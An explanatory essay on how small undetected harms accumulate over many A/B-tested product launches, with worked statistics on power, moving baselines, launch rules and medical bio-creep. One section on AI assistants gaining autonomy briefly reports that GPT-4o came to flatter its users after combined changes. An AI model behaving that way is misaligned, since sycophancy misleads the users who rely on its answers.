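# Undetected Harm That Accumulates Over Many Feature Launches

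## How products change one tested launch at a time

Companies that run websites, apps and other online services usually change them through a long series of small releases. Before most releases, they run an experiment on a sample of users to see whether the change does any damage. An experiment can miss a small harm, which then reaches every user along with the change, and the next release builds on it. After a few hundred releases, the product may be much slower or lose people's work much more often, even though every release passed its experiment.

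*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports that the larger companies start over 100 new experimental versions every business day. The music service Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments a year.

### How an A/B test works

The usual experiment is the A/B test, which shows a changed product to one random group of users (the treatment group) and the current product to another (the control group), then compares them. Software assigns users to the groups. At Spotify, a formula computes each user's group from their ID, which is as good as assigning them at random but gives the same person the same version on every visit. Both groups use the product over the same days, so a holiday or an outage affects both alike, and any systematic difference between them comes from the change.

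Without randomly assigned groups, the comparison can mislead badly. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) report that Microsoft Office 365 customers who saw more error messages were less likely to cancel. This happened because heavy users see more error messages and also cancel less.

A typical test starts with a small share of users, to catch gross mistakes, and then moves to an even split, which gives the most sensitive comparison. It runs for at least a week, to cover weekdays and a weekend, and often for several. The team then looks at the metric it hoped to improve and at a set of harm metrics, which measure the rates of bad outcomes, such as complaints or lost data, that the launch should not raise. (Spotify and others call these "guardrail metrics".) Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing that added extra links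 to advertisements. Revenue went up, but pages loaded more slowly and users' engagement suffered. The team then showed fewer ads on average to make up for the space the links took. Revenue still rose by tens of millions of dollars a year, and the effect on users was neutral.

If the target metric looks good and no harm metric shows a significant worsening, the company launches the change, releasing it to all users as part of the current product.

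### What one test can detect

The team behind an invented note-taking app measures harm as the share of users who complain within two weeks. The team gives a new version to 20,000 random users, the treatment group, and leaves another 20,000 on the current one, the control group. In the control group 800 people complain, or 4.00%, and in the treatment group 850 do, or 4.25%. The team has to decide whether the difference of 0.25 percentage points means the change made the app worse.

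Two random groups would differ a little even if everyone had the same version. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For a difference between two groups of *n* users each, it is σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of the metric from user to user. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*). Here that is about 0.038, and the standard error is about 0.2 points.

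A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the long run, 95 out of 100 such intervals contain the true difference. The app's interval runs from −0.14 to +0.64 points. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if the interval excludes zero. A change with no effect would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The app's interval includes zero, so the rise in complaints is not significant, and the change launches under the ordinary rule.

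Power is the chance that a test flags an effect of a given size when that effect is real. Suppose the new version truly adds 0.2 points, or one more complaint for every 500 users. The test flags this increase only if the observed difference exceeds 0.39 points, which happens about 17% of the time, so it misses a real harm of this size about five times in six.

Most companies aim for 80% power. Kohavi and colleagues show that this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which for the app means a rise in complaints from 4% to nearly 4.6%. They give a rule for the number of users needed in each group, *n* = 16σ²/δ², where δ is the smallest effect the team wants to detect. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of users needed. To detect the 0.2-point harm with 80% power, the app would need about 154,000 users in each group. In the paper's example, a site where 3.7% of visitors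 buy something needs 41,642 visitors per group to detect a 10% relative change in that rate.

Rare harms are much harder to detect. If an app loses the data of one user in 10,000, then by the same formula a test would need about 16 million users per group to detect a 10% increase in that rate. Few products have that many users available for a test, and the events people mind most are often rare.

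### What "no significant harm" means

The change to the note-taking app might have cut complaints slightly or raised them by a sixth, and the test could not distinguish either case from no change. "No significant harm" means only that the test did not detect a difference, but it is easy to misread as a finding that the change is harmless.

According to *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, 2026), most experimentation platforms build this mistake into their launch rule. The paper examines "neutral" launches, such as code migrations and software upgrades, which should leave the metrics unchanged. Platforms usually pass such a launch if its confidence interval contains zero. Less data makes the interval wider and so more likely to contain zero. If the note-taking team had tested only 2,000 users per group, the change would have passed even if complaints had gone from 4.0%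 to 5.2% in the test. With very large groups, the same rule can block a launch over a trivial difference. A team that wants its launch to pass therefore has an incentive to collect little data.

### The moving baseline

Missed harms would matter less if someone later compared the product with a much older version, but routine testing does not include this comparison. Version 101 is tested against version 100, and if it passes, version 102 is tested against version 101. Each change is compared with the latest version, which already contains the effects of all earlier launches. This practice is called a moving baseline. A harm missed in March is present in both groups of every test from April onwards, so it cancels out.

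Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* gives an example in which one launch slows the app by 5 milliseconds and passes its test because the company tolerates a slowdown of that size. Fifty such launches in a year slow the app by 250 milliseconds. Spotify ships thousands of tested changes a year and treats this as a real operational concern. It says its app's startup time can get measurably worse over a year without any one experiment being responsible.

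Whether harm accumulates depends on drift, the average true change in a harm metric per launch. If drift is zero, small harms and small improvements roughly offset each other. If it is positive, 300 launches add about 300 times the drift in harm. A/B testing does not by itself make drift positive, and some launches reduce harm by fixing bugs.

There are still reasons to expect it to be positive in a mature product. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, argues that improvements get harder to find once a company has refined a product for years, while introducing a crash or a slow page stays just as easy. Spotify's rollbacks catch many of these problems, but only the ones large enough to detect. Alcain and colleagues add that teams rework a change and test it again until a version passes, and some versions pass by luck.

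The harm from drift grows with the number of launches, and AI coding tools have made launching easier. Rydberg imagines a team that goes from shipping 10 features a quarter to shipping 40. If half of them fail to improve the product, Rydberg counts 20 bad features a quarter instead of five. This count overstates the harm, because a feature can fail to improve a product without making it worse. But the number of harmful features would still increase fourfold if their share of launches stayed the same.

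Many companies track the complaint rate on a chart, as Spotify recommends. But the rate also changes with the seasons, with new kinds of customers and with the phones people buy. If crashes have risen over six months, the chart alone cannot show how much of the rise came from launches. Companies began comparing random groups of users because of this problem, which is much larger over a year than over two weeks.

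### Three ways a total goes wrong

**Many small harms add up.** Each launch does a little real damage that its test lacks the power to detect, as in the 250-millisecond example. More users would in principle solve this, but the number needed grows with the square of the precision. Even harms that are not especially small can be hard to detect when several overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company, which makes the AI system Claude, at first struggled to tell the effect of three faulty changes from normal variation in user feedback.

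**Some harms appear only in combination.** An interaction is the difference between the effect of two changes together and the sum of their separate effects. For example, an assistant might gain the ability to send email and, separately, the ability to run tasks overnight. If each ability alone adds 0.1 points to the complaint rate and the two together add 0.5, the interaction is 0.3 points. The extra complaints may come from emails sent overnight, when nobody is there to stop them.

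If the company launches email first and tests overnight tasks afterwards, everyone in the second test already has email, so the estimate for overnight tasks includes the interaction between the two. The test can detect that interaction if it has enough statistical power. If the two tests instead run at the same time on small slices of users, they miss the interaction because hardly anyone has both changes. A company can also miss an interaction when it tests changes separately and ships them as a bundle, unless its check of the whole bundle measures the right thing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, had each looked beneficial alone and may together have made it flatter its users.

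**Other harms grow with time.** The initial effect of a change can differ from its lasting effect, for instance when users try a new feature out of curiosity and then tire of it. If a team suspects this, Kohavi and Longbotham advise running the test long enough to estimate the lasting effect. An assistant that saves wrong notes about a user may do almost no damage during a two-week test and a good deal in a year, as the notes pile up and the user stops checking them. Adding users to the two-week test would not reveal the later damage. Once the company has launched to everybody, it no longer has a control group that would help it notice the growing harm.

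### Launches that add autonomy

AI assistants now change piecemeal too, and many of the changes add autonomy, the amount an AI system does without a person starting, approving or checking the step. Claude is a convenient example because Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list its launches by date. The table adds an August 2026 launch in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

| Date | Launch | What a person no longer has to do |
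|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude in Chrome follows an approved plan | Give permission for each step in the browser |
| February 2026 | Scheduled tasks in Cowork, Claude's tool for office work | Start a recurring task each time |
| March 2026 | Claude operates the user's computer | Sit at the machine while it works |
| July 2026 | Claude can send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365 | Send the message |
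| July 2026 | Cowork runs remotely | Keep a laptop open |
| August 2026 | Automatic checks become the default in Claude Code | Approve commands one by one |

In October 2026 Anthropic also opened a preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it released shared cloud-based agents for office teams, which "can keep working even when you're not", according to its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, new 'always-on agents' you can assign tasks to*, reported that in September it launched Dots, always-on agents that carry out assigned tasks in the background on their own cloud computer.

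The August change to Claude Code shows how reasonable such a step can look. Previously the user approved the commands that the agent wanted to run. Now a separate program, called a classifier, checks each command and blocks those that look harmful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) attributes the change to the delays that manual review causes when sessions last for hours or several run at once. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users had been approving 97% of the prompts anyway, and the automatic checks matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested.

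That is good evidence for the launch as a single step, but it is a comparison with a moving baseline. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, though Anthropic itself takes the 97% as a sign that approving can become a habit. If so, the new checks had to match people who had partly stopped reading, which is easier than matching the attentive reviewers the prompts were meant to involve.

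Autonomy launches are also awkward to test because several of those in the table arrived as previews that people chose to try, or as features that an administrator had to switch on. People who volunteer for an agent that runs overnight differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups runs into the Office 365 problem again. A company can still randomise who gets the offer, but then only some of the treatment group uses the feature, which shrinks the measured effect.

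A team that changes its product in this way needs to know how much harm its tests could have missed, what launch rule would keep total harm within a limit the company has chosen, how much harm has actually built up, and which launches caused it. The team can answer the first question from the standard errors of tests it has already run, without collecting new data.

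## How much harm a series of tests can let through

A team can use a test's standard error to work out how large a harm that test can miss. To work out the total harm a series of tests can miss, it also needs the average and spread of the changes' true effects, which it never observes directly.

The note-taking app has grown, and its team now tracks lost notes, a rarer and more serious harm than complaints. During any two-week test period, 1 user in 1,000 loses a note. Each test gives a new version to 500,000 randomly chosen users and leaves another 500,000 on the current one.

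### What one test misses

If the two versions are equally safe, about 500 users in each group will lose a note. A count of rare, independent events typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value, which here is 22, or 4.5% of 500. Comparing the groups combines the random errors of both, so the typical error is √2 times as large, or about 6.3%.

The log change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new rate to the old one. It is useful because successive log changes add up, whereas percentage changes have to be compounded. For small changes the two are almost equal (a 2% rise is a log change of 0.0198). The standard error of the log change is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063.

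The team launches a change unless lost notes increase significantly in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The estimate must therefore exceed 1.96 × 0.063 = 0.124 to stop a launch, which means roughly 13% more users losing notes in the treatment group than in the control group, for example 566 against 500.

Suppose a change truly raises the rate by 2%. Its estimate is centred on 0.0198, so it crosses the line only if chance adds another 0.104, or 1.65 standard errors. This happens about 5% of the time. A change with no effect crosses it 2.5% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the two. The rule stops a 5% rise in 12% of tests, a 10% rise in 33% and a 20% rise in 82%. By the sample-size formula, detecting the 2% rise with 80% power would take about 40 million users per group, 80 times as many as the team has.

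Even the 82% chance of catching the harm assumes that the team tests a change only once. If the team tests three slightly reworked versions, each with the same 20% harm, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.82³, or 45%. Alcain and colleagues warn about this retesting problem.

A million users per test is not small by industry standards. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests of common website design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users each. The tests still lacked the power to measure effects on purchases or revenue per user in a practical time, so the team had to use more sensitive metrics such as clicks.

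### Two hundred changes

Suppose 200 changes have all passed on benefit, meaning that each did well on the metric it was supposed to improve. Their true log changes in lost notes follow a normal distribution with mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.02. Nearly all the effects are small, between a 3.4% fall and a 4.5% rise in lost notes, and about 40% of the changes reduce lost notes.

The team sees only estimates, which vary because the true effects differ and each test adds random error. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.063²), or 0.066. A change launches if its estimate is below 0.124, which is 1.79 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable falls below that point 96.4% of the time, so about 193 of the 200 changes launch.

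The launched changes are slightly less harmful on average than the full set, because the rule stops some of the worst. For a normal distribution, the average true effect of the launched changes is

μ − (σ²/*s*) × φ(*a*)/Φ(*a*),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects, *s* is the standard deviation of the estimates, and *a* is the 1.79 just calculated. Φ(*a*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *a*, and φ(*a*) is the height of its curve at that point. This gives 0.005 − 0.0060 × 0.083, or 0.0045 per launch.

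The total log change is then 193 × 0.0045 = 0.87. Since e^0.87 is about 2.4, lost notes rise from 1.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 users.

With no harm check, the 200 changes would have produced a total log change of 200 × 0.005 = 1.0, a 2.7-fold rise. The check stopped seven changes and prevented only 13% of that log change, although the team ran every test correctly.

The calculation holds the standard error at 0.063 throughout, which slightly overstates the harm. As lost notes become more common, each test records more of them and becomes more precise, so the standard error falls to about 0.042 by the end of the series. Allowing for this lowers the total to about 0.83, or a 2.3-fold rise.

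The sum also ignores interactions between changes, which could make the true total higher. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) make the same simplification in *A/B Testing*, where they model experiments at Bing. They note that the industry mostly runs tests in parallel and analyses each alone, which relies on a similar assumption.

### Why harm outgrows the noise

The 193 small effects, some good and some bad, cancel only in part. The random differences between launches tend to offset each other. Their variances add, so over *n* launches the standard deviation of the total is about 0.02 × √*n*. The average effect has the same sign every time, so it contributes 0.0045 × *n* to the total.

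| Launches | Average total log change | Typical scatter | Lost notes per 1,000 users, on average path | Chance that the rate has risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.25 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.57 | 99% |
| 193 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 99.9% |

After about 20 launches, the accumulated harm is as large as the scatter, and it then exceeds the scatter by a growing margin. In 95% of such series, the final rate would be between 1.4 and 4.1 times the starting rate.

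The company has some control over how many features it launches, and its incentives may push it to launch more. If the team split the same users among 400 tests of 250,000 per group, the standard error of each test would rise to 0.089. With the same distribution of true effects, lost notes would rise about sixfold.

In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why product teams might run many imprecise tests of unambitious ideas. Teams in the model earn credit for the measured gains of whatever they launch, and a noisy test is more likely to show a large gain by luck. As testing gets cheaper, the number of tests approaches the maximum the team can afford and their precision falls towards zero.

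Kessler also reports that in 2024 the team running a heavily used part of Amazon's service began to score tests with estimates that discount noise. The number of tests then fell by about 15%, their standard errors by over 30%, and launches by more than half. Another part of Amazon, which kept the old scoring, showed no such shift. The first team changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring alone may not explain these drops.

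### If the average change is harmless

The 2.4-fold rise depends heavily on the assumed mean of 0.005. If the mean is zero, undetected improvements offset undetected harms, and the argument that harm steadily accumulates fails.

Even in the original example, helpful changes offset much of the harm. Before the harm check, the roughly 120 harmful changes add 2.15 to the log rate and the 80 helpful ones subtract 1.15, so the net increase is 1.0, less than half of the gross harm. Adding up only the harms that tests might have missed would therefore greatly overestimate the damage.

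With the rest of the example unchanged, the outcome for different means is:

| Mean true log change of the 200 changes | Total log change after launches | Lost notes per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.002 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.005 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 0.010 | 1.80 | 6.1 |

At a mean of zero, the product improves a little because the harm check stops more bad changes than good ones. The total can still vary by about 0.28 in either direction, a 24% fall or a 32% rise. About one series in 25 would end with lost notes up by half or more. Such a rise would be due to chance, and further launches would not tend to make it worse.

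A team needs to know which row of the table applies to it, but its tests provide little evidence about which one. If it averages the estimates from all 200 tests, including those for changes it did not launch, the standard error of the average is 0.066/√200, or 0.0047, almost as large as the 0.005 it is trying to detect. Detecting a mean of 0.005 with 80% power would take about 1,400 tests. Averaging only the launched changes would bias the estimate. A holdout group would measure the total effect more directly.

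### How choosing winners can create drift

Drift can be positive even if the average idea does no harm. Companies launch the ideas that score well on benefit, and if ideas that bring more benefit also tend to bring more harm, the launched ideas will tend to be more harmful than the average idea.

Suppose the team tests 1,000 ideas whose true effects on lost notes average zero, and keeps the 200 with the best estimated benefit. The average harm among those 200, which is the drift before the harm check, is

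drift = correlation × accuracy × selection intensity × spread.

*Correlation* is measured across ideas, between the true effect on benefit and the true effect on harm. *Accuracy* is the correlation between the estimated and the true benefit, which is 1 for a perfect test and near 0 for a very noisy one. *Selection intensity* is how far the average estimated benefit of the chosen ideas lies above that of all ideas, in standard deviations of the estimates. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the true effects on harm.

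If all these quantities are normally distributed, the formula follows in two steps. First, keeping the top fifth of ideas puts the average chosen estimate 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the selection intensity is 1.4. Second, for each standard deviation of estimated benefit, an idea's harm effect is higher on average by r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between estimated benefit and true harm. If the test's random error is unrelated to the true effects, r is the product of the formula's first two terms. With a correlation of 0.3, an accuracy of 0.6 and a spread of 0.02, the drift is 0.3 × 0.6 × 1.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.005, the value in the running example.

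Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, derive the same relationship for a related problem at Netflix, where teams choose launches by a quick proxy metric but care about a slower one. The formula uses the correlation between the effects of changes, so it can't use a correlation across users, such as the probable tendency of people who write more notes to lose more notes. Chou and colleagues illustrate the difference with clickbait. Highly engaged users may be more likely to stay subscribed, but getting more clicks with misleading titles does not make people stay.

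The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and its sign could vary from product to product. A change that gets people to do more in the app gives them more chances to lose something, but a change that makes the app faster may both please users and prevent crashes. In that case the correlation is negative, and choosing winners reduces harm. A company cannot read the correlation directly off its test results, because both estimates come from the same users and share some of their random error.

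Measuring benefit more accurately increases the drift. If accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the drift rises from 0.005 to 0.0076, because the launches bring more real benefit and more of the harm that goes with it. To protect users, the team would need more precise harm tests or a launch rule that accounts for expected harm.

Harm can accumulate even when tests have no noise. *Seesaw Experimentation* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2024) models a company with two goals, such as revenue and user satisfaction. At any time, the company tests for only one goal, measures it perfectly, and adopts every change that improves it. In the model, the average idea is slightly bad for both goals. Total performance can decline even though every adopted change improves the goal it was tested on.

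Whether the total falls depends on the correlation between the effects on the two goals and on the size of the average effect relative to the spread of effects. In the model, if the average effect is a quarter of a standard deviation below zero, the total falls when the correlation is below about −0.48. If the average effect is a full standard deviation below zero, the total falls even with a positive correlation of up to about 0.31. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate these numbers for any company, but it does report that industry experts at a large Chinese platform say tests there rarely track effects on other products.

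### What companies have measured

Several large companies have estimated the distribution of true effects across their experiments. The variance of the estimated effects is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the test error, so the usual method subtracts the known error variance to find the variance of the true effects. *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes* (Burson and Kessler, 2026) fits such a model to thousands of tests at Amazon for four unnamed metrics. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for a key metric at Bing.

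| Source | Mean true effect | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, metric A | 0.0012% | 0.021% | 0.06 |
| Amazon, metric B | 0.0008% | 0.028% | 0.03 |
| Amazon, metric C | 0.011% | 0.26% | 0.04 |
| Amazon, metric D | 0.0036% | 0.080% | 0.05 |
| Bing, key metric | −0.0012% | 0.018% | −0.07 |
| Running example, 200 chosen changes | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 |

The near-zero means fit the assumption that the average idea has little effect. They do not test the selection argument, because they cover all experiments, not just the winners. The Bing figures support one of the formula's inputs. A typical Bing test had 20 million users and a standard error of 0.022%, which implies an accuracy of about 0.63.

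The 2% spread is the weakest part of the example, since it is about eight times the largest Amazon figure and roughly a hundred times the smallest. If lost notes varied as little as Amazon's metric C, the same formula would give a drift of about 0.00065, and 200 changes would raise the rate by about 14% instead of multiplying it by 2.4.

A rare harm may vary more than a broad business metric, because one bug that affects a few hundred people hardly moves total revenue but can move a rate of 1 in 1,000 a lot. Smaller products may also see larger effects. *Test & Roll* (2018) analyses 2,101 website tests in which the observed relative changes in click rates were mostly between −60% and +60%, although much of that range must be random error. Neither point establishes a 2% spread for a harm metric.

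The normal distribution is also doubtful. At Bing the best-fitting distribution has very fat tails, so most changes have almost no effect and a few have large effects. Its variance is infinite, so the square-root rule for scatter would not apply to it. Burson and Kessler found that a handful of extreme results could change the estimated spread for one Amazon metric from 0.016% to 0.9%, and they could not always tell real effects from faulty data. If harms have fat tails too, more of the total comes from large harms that tests can catch, and the example overstates the harm that tests miss. Medium-sized harms are still a problem, since two-thirds of 10% rises pass the team's test.

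Most of the evidence on whether effects are positive or negative on average concerns metrics that companies want to improve. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) reports that true effects usually centre on zero, and treats a mean of zero or below as realistic for a mature programme. The Amazon means are slightly positive, but the metrics are not named, so it is unclear whether an increase is good. The mean observed effect in the website tests was also slightly positive.

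Spotify's *Beyond Winning* says that experiment results in most products "skew negative", but illustrates this with a schematic drawing instead of data. In the parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, only about 12% of tests find a winner. Keeping the top 12% of ideas would mean a selection intensity of about 1.7, compared with 1.4 in the example. Rydberg reports that Spotify rolls back 42% of experiments, while 3.5% of changes are stopped in the example. This suggests that detectable harms are common at Spotify, though the 42% also seems to include changes that failed to help.

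None of these sources gives the mean true effect on a named harm such as crashes, complaints or lost data. Kessler comes closest by covering a secondary metric that Amazon wanted to protect, but reports only how its spread and precision changed. A company with a few thousand past tests could estimate the mean and spread of the true effects on its own harm metrics. Burson and Kessler suggest giving less weight to any result more than 15 standard deviations from the model's prediction. At Amazon, this affected fewer than 0.1% of tests and made the estimates much more stable from one half-year to the next.

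## Launch rules that limit the total harm

The note-taking team's harm check stopped only seven of 200 changes, and the rate of lost notes rose 2.4-fold. Two stricter rules would have kept it from rising, but only by blocking most of the changes. Neither rule can guarantee that total harm stays within a chosen limit over a long series of launches, because both compare each change only with the version before it.

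### Three rules for a single launch

The team's current rule, the interval rule, launches a change unless lost notes rise significantly.

Under a margin rule, before launching a change, a team must show that any harm is acceptably small. The team chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it will tolerate, and launches only if the whole confidence interval for the worsening is below that margin. Drug regulators use the same test. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a treatment that is worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

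For lost notes, a 10% margin is a log change of 0.095. The upper end of the interval lies 0.124 above the estimate, so a change passes only if the estimate is below −0.029, or about 3% fewer lost notes in the treatment group. A change with no effect fails this test two times out of three. With a 1% margin it fails 96% of the time, and the team would need 157 million users per group to pass four out of five neutral changes. Alcain and colleagues say that practitioners often abandon margin tests for this reason and go back to the interval rule. Teams can also choose whatever margin their available users can support, but the European Medicines Agency calls this bad practice and wants sponsors to admit that the trial cannot show what they hoped to show.

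Alcain and colleagues propose a loss rule, which blocks a launch if its expected Bayesian loss is above a threshold. A Bayesian calculation starts from a belief about the true effect, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Their prior is flat, meaning that it treats every size of effect as equally likely before the test. After the test, the true effect θ then follows a normal distribution centred on the estimate *m*, with the standard error *s* as its standard deviation. The loss is θ if the change does harm and zero if it does not. The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution:

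EBL = ∫₀^∞ θ *p*(θ) dθ.

To solve the integral, write θ as *m* + *sz*, where *z* is a standard normal variable. The change does harm when *z* is above −*m*/*s*, and the integral splits into two parts. One is *m* times the probability of harm, which is Φ(*m*/*s*). The other is *s* times the integral of *z*φ(*z*) from −*m*/*s* upwards. That integral equals φ(*m*/*s*), because the slope of φ at any point *z* is −*z*φ(*z*). So

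EBL = *m* Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s* φ(*m*/*s*).

The signs differ in the original paper, where a positive effect is good. The formula needs only the estimate and its standard error, which testing platforms already report.

If the note-taking team sees no difference between its groups, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.063, or 2.5%. This is the 50% chance of harm times the average harm of 5% if there is any. With a quarter of the users, the standard error and the expected loss would both double, while the chance of harm would still be 50%. Noise therefore makes a test harder to pass under the expected-loss rule, whereas it makes a test easier to pass under the interval rule.

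### Seventeen decisions at Meta

Alcain and colleagues checked the loss rule against 17 past launch decisions at Meta, in which an expert committee had launched 14 changes and blocked three. With a threshold of 1%, the rule gave the same decision as the committee in all 17 cases. The researchers had chosen that threshold to fit these decisions, so they also tested the rule on each case with a threshold fitted to the other 16. In that test, the rule matched all 14 launches but only two of the three blocks.

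This comparison only weakly supports the loss rule. A simpler rule, which blocks a launch if the chance of harm exceeds 80%, scored the same because the tests all had similar standard errors. Also, the comparison measures agreement with a committee, and nobody knows which of the 17 changes did harm.

The 1% threshold doesn't carry over directly to other products, because its effect depends on the standard error. At Meta it gave the same decisions as the 80% rule, which implies standard errors of about 1%. A change there could look 0.9% worse and still launch. The note-taking team's standard error is 6.3%, so the expected loss drops to 1% only when the estimate is −0.040. The team can therefore launch only if the test shows lost notes falling by at least about 4%. A change with no effect produces such an estimate 26% of the time, so the rule blocks about 74% of neutral changes. Reducing that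 share to 20% would take about 18 million users per group.

In return, the loss rule protects better against larger harms. A change that raises lost notes by 10% passes the interval rule two times out of three, but it passes the loss rule less than 2% of the time.

### The rules over 200 launches

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the note-taking team's 200 changes. Lost notes start at 1.0 per 1,000 users. The right-hand columns show the same with 100 times as many users.

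| Rule | Launches, 500,000 users per group | Lost notes per 1,000 | Launches, 50 million users per group | Lost notes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm check | 200 | 2.7 | 200 | 2.7 |
| Interval rule | 193 | 2.4 | 128 | 0.45 |
| 10% margin | 61 | 0.89 | 200 | 2.7 |
| 1% expected loss | 49 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.41 |

With the tests the team can run, the margin and loss rules both leave the product slightly safer than it was at the start. They do this by rejecting 139 and 151 changes, respectively, that had done well on the metric they were meant to improve, which gives teams a strong reason to try again. A neutral change has a 60% chance of passing the loss rule at least once in three attempts.

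More data helps the interval and loss rules but makes the margin rule ineffective. A very large test can show that a change raises lost notes by only 5%, and a 10% margin would then allow the launch. The margin limits the harm from each launch but not the total across launches. Even 200 launches that each add 1% would multiply lost notes by 7.3.

The loss rule blocks so many launches in large part because its flat prior treats a 30% effect as being as likely as a 1% effect. Alcain and colleagues suggest estimating the usual size of effects from past launches, a form of shrinkage. If the team knew the true mean and spread of its changes' effects, the same 1% threshold would block 51% of neutral launches instead of 74%. About 92 of the 200 changes would launch, and lost notes would end roughly where they began. But the team would need to know the mean, and its tests provide little information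 about it.

### Why expected losses do not add up to net harm

In the running example, adding up the expected losses recorded for each launch greatly overstates the harm to date. Under the interval rule, the expected losses of the 193 launches sum to about 6.7 on the log scale, but the true total is 0.87. Under the loss rule, the expected losses of the 49 launches sum to about 0.21, which would mean a rise of more than 20% in lost notes, but lost notes fall by about 12%.

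The main fault is that the loss includes harms but not gains. If the team launched all 200 changes and calculated each loss from the true distribution of effects, the losses would sum to about 2.15, which is the gross harm from the harmful changes. The flat prior makes the error larger because it treats random scatter in the estimates as real effects.

The sum is not a safe upper limit either. Suppose the average change raised lost notes by 5%, ten times as much as in the example. About 17 of 200 changes would still pass the loss rule by luck. Each would have a calculated loss below 1% but would actually raise lost notes by about 4%, and together they would nearly double the rate of lost notes.

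### A budget for the whole series

A company could instead set a harm budget, which limits the total, and divide it among launches. Suppose it decides that lost notes may rise by at most 20% over 200 launches. With equal shares, each launch may increase lost notes by at most 0.1%.

No test can verify that a launch stays within 0.1%. Even a fairly lenient test, one-sided at the 5% level with 80% power, needs a standard error of 0.001/2.49, or 0.0004. The team's standard error is 157 times larger. Because the required number of users grows with the square of that ratio, the test would need roughly 25,000 times as many users, or 12 billion per group. Launching less often does not solve the problem. Even with only ten launches, each allowed 2% harm, every test would need about 31 million users per group.

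The total harm is much easier to detect than the harm from each launch. If the team gives 500,000 users the version from before the 200 launches and another 500,000 the current one, an ordinary test detects a 20% rise in harm 82% of the time. The team therefore has to measure the total directly, by comparing the current version with one that stays fixed.

### Bio-creep in medicine

Medical researchers have worried about moving baselines for over 20 years. Once an effective drug exists for a serious disease, doctors usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo. Researchers therefore test a new drug against the existing one and require only that it not be much worse. If drug B is slightly worse than A, C is slightly worse than B, and so on, a drug no better than a placebo could eventually win approval, a problem statisticians call bio-creep.

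The same thing can happen with medical devices when researchers test each generation only against the one before. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a 2021 review of heart trials, raises this concern about coronary stents and artificial valves. Some of these trials used margins that let the event rate grow by more than half.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated how often this would happen. Each simulated series had 11 trials with 500 patients per group. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and the true rate of bad outcomes was 1.5 times as high on placebo as on the drug. The next ten trials each compared a new drug with the current standard. A new drug won approval if the trial showed that it kept at least half of the standard's advantage over placebo. It became the next standard only if its estimated advantage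 over placebo was also larger than the old standard's. The simulation ran 1,000 series for each combination of the new drugs' average quality, the spread in their quality and the length of the trials.

The table gives the highest share, across all settings, of series that approved at least one bad drug. A drug is "ineffective" if patients on placebo did at most 1.1 times as badly as patients on the drug, and "harmful" if patients on placebo did better.

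| Condition | Approved an ineffective drug | Approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Older drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Effect varies at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Effect declines steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Effect declines and analysts ignore the uncertainty in it | 48% | 36% |

When drugs' effects stayed constant, most settings produced no approvals of ineffective drugs, and larger trials made such approvals even rarer. A drug's effect could change because the simulated patients differed in whether they responded to that class of drugs. In the declining case, the share who could respond fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Larger trials then helped much less, and in the worst setting, trials with five times as many events reduced approvals of ineffective drugs only from 16.3% to 10.2%. A company would have the same problem if the protection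 its old version gave had weakened since it was last measured.

Ineffective approvals also came late in the series, typically around the ninth trial in the case the researchers examined closely. They were more common when the original placebo trial had overestimated the first drug's effect, because every later comparison relied on that estimate.

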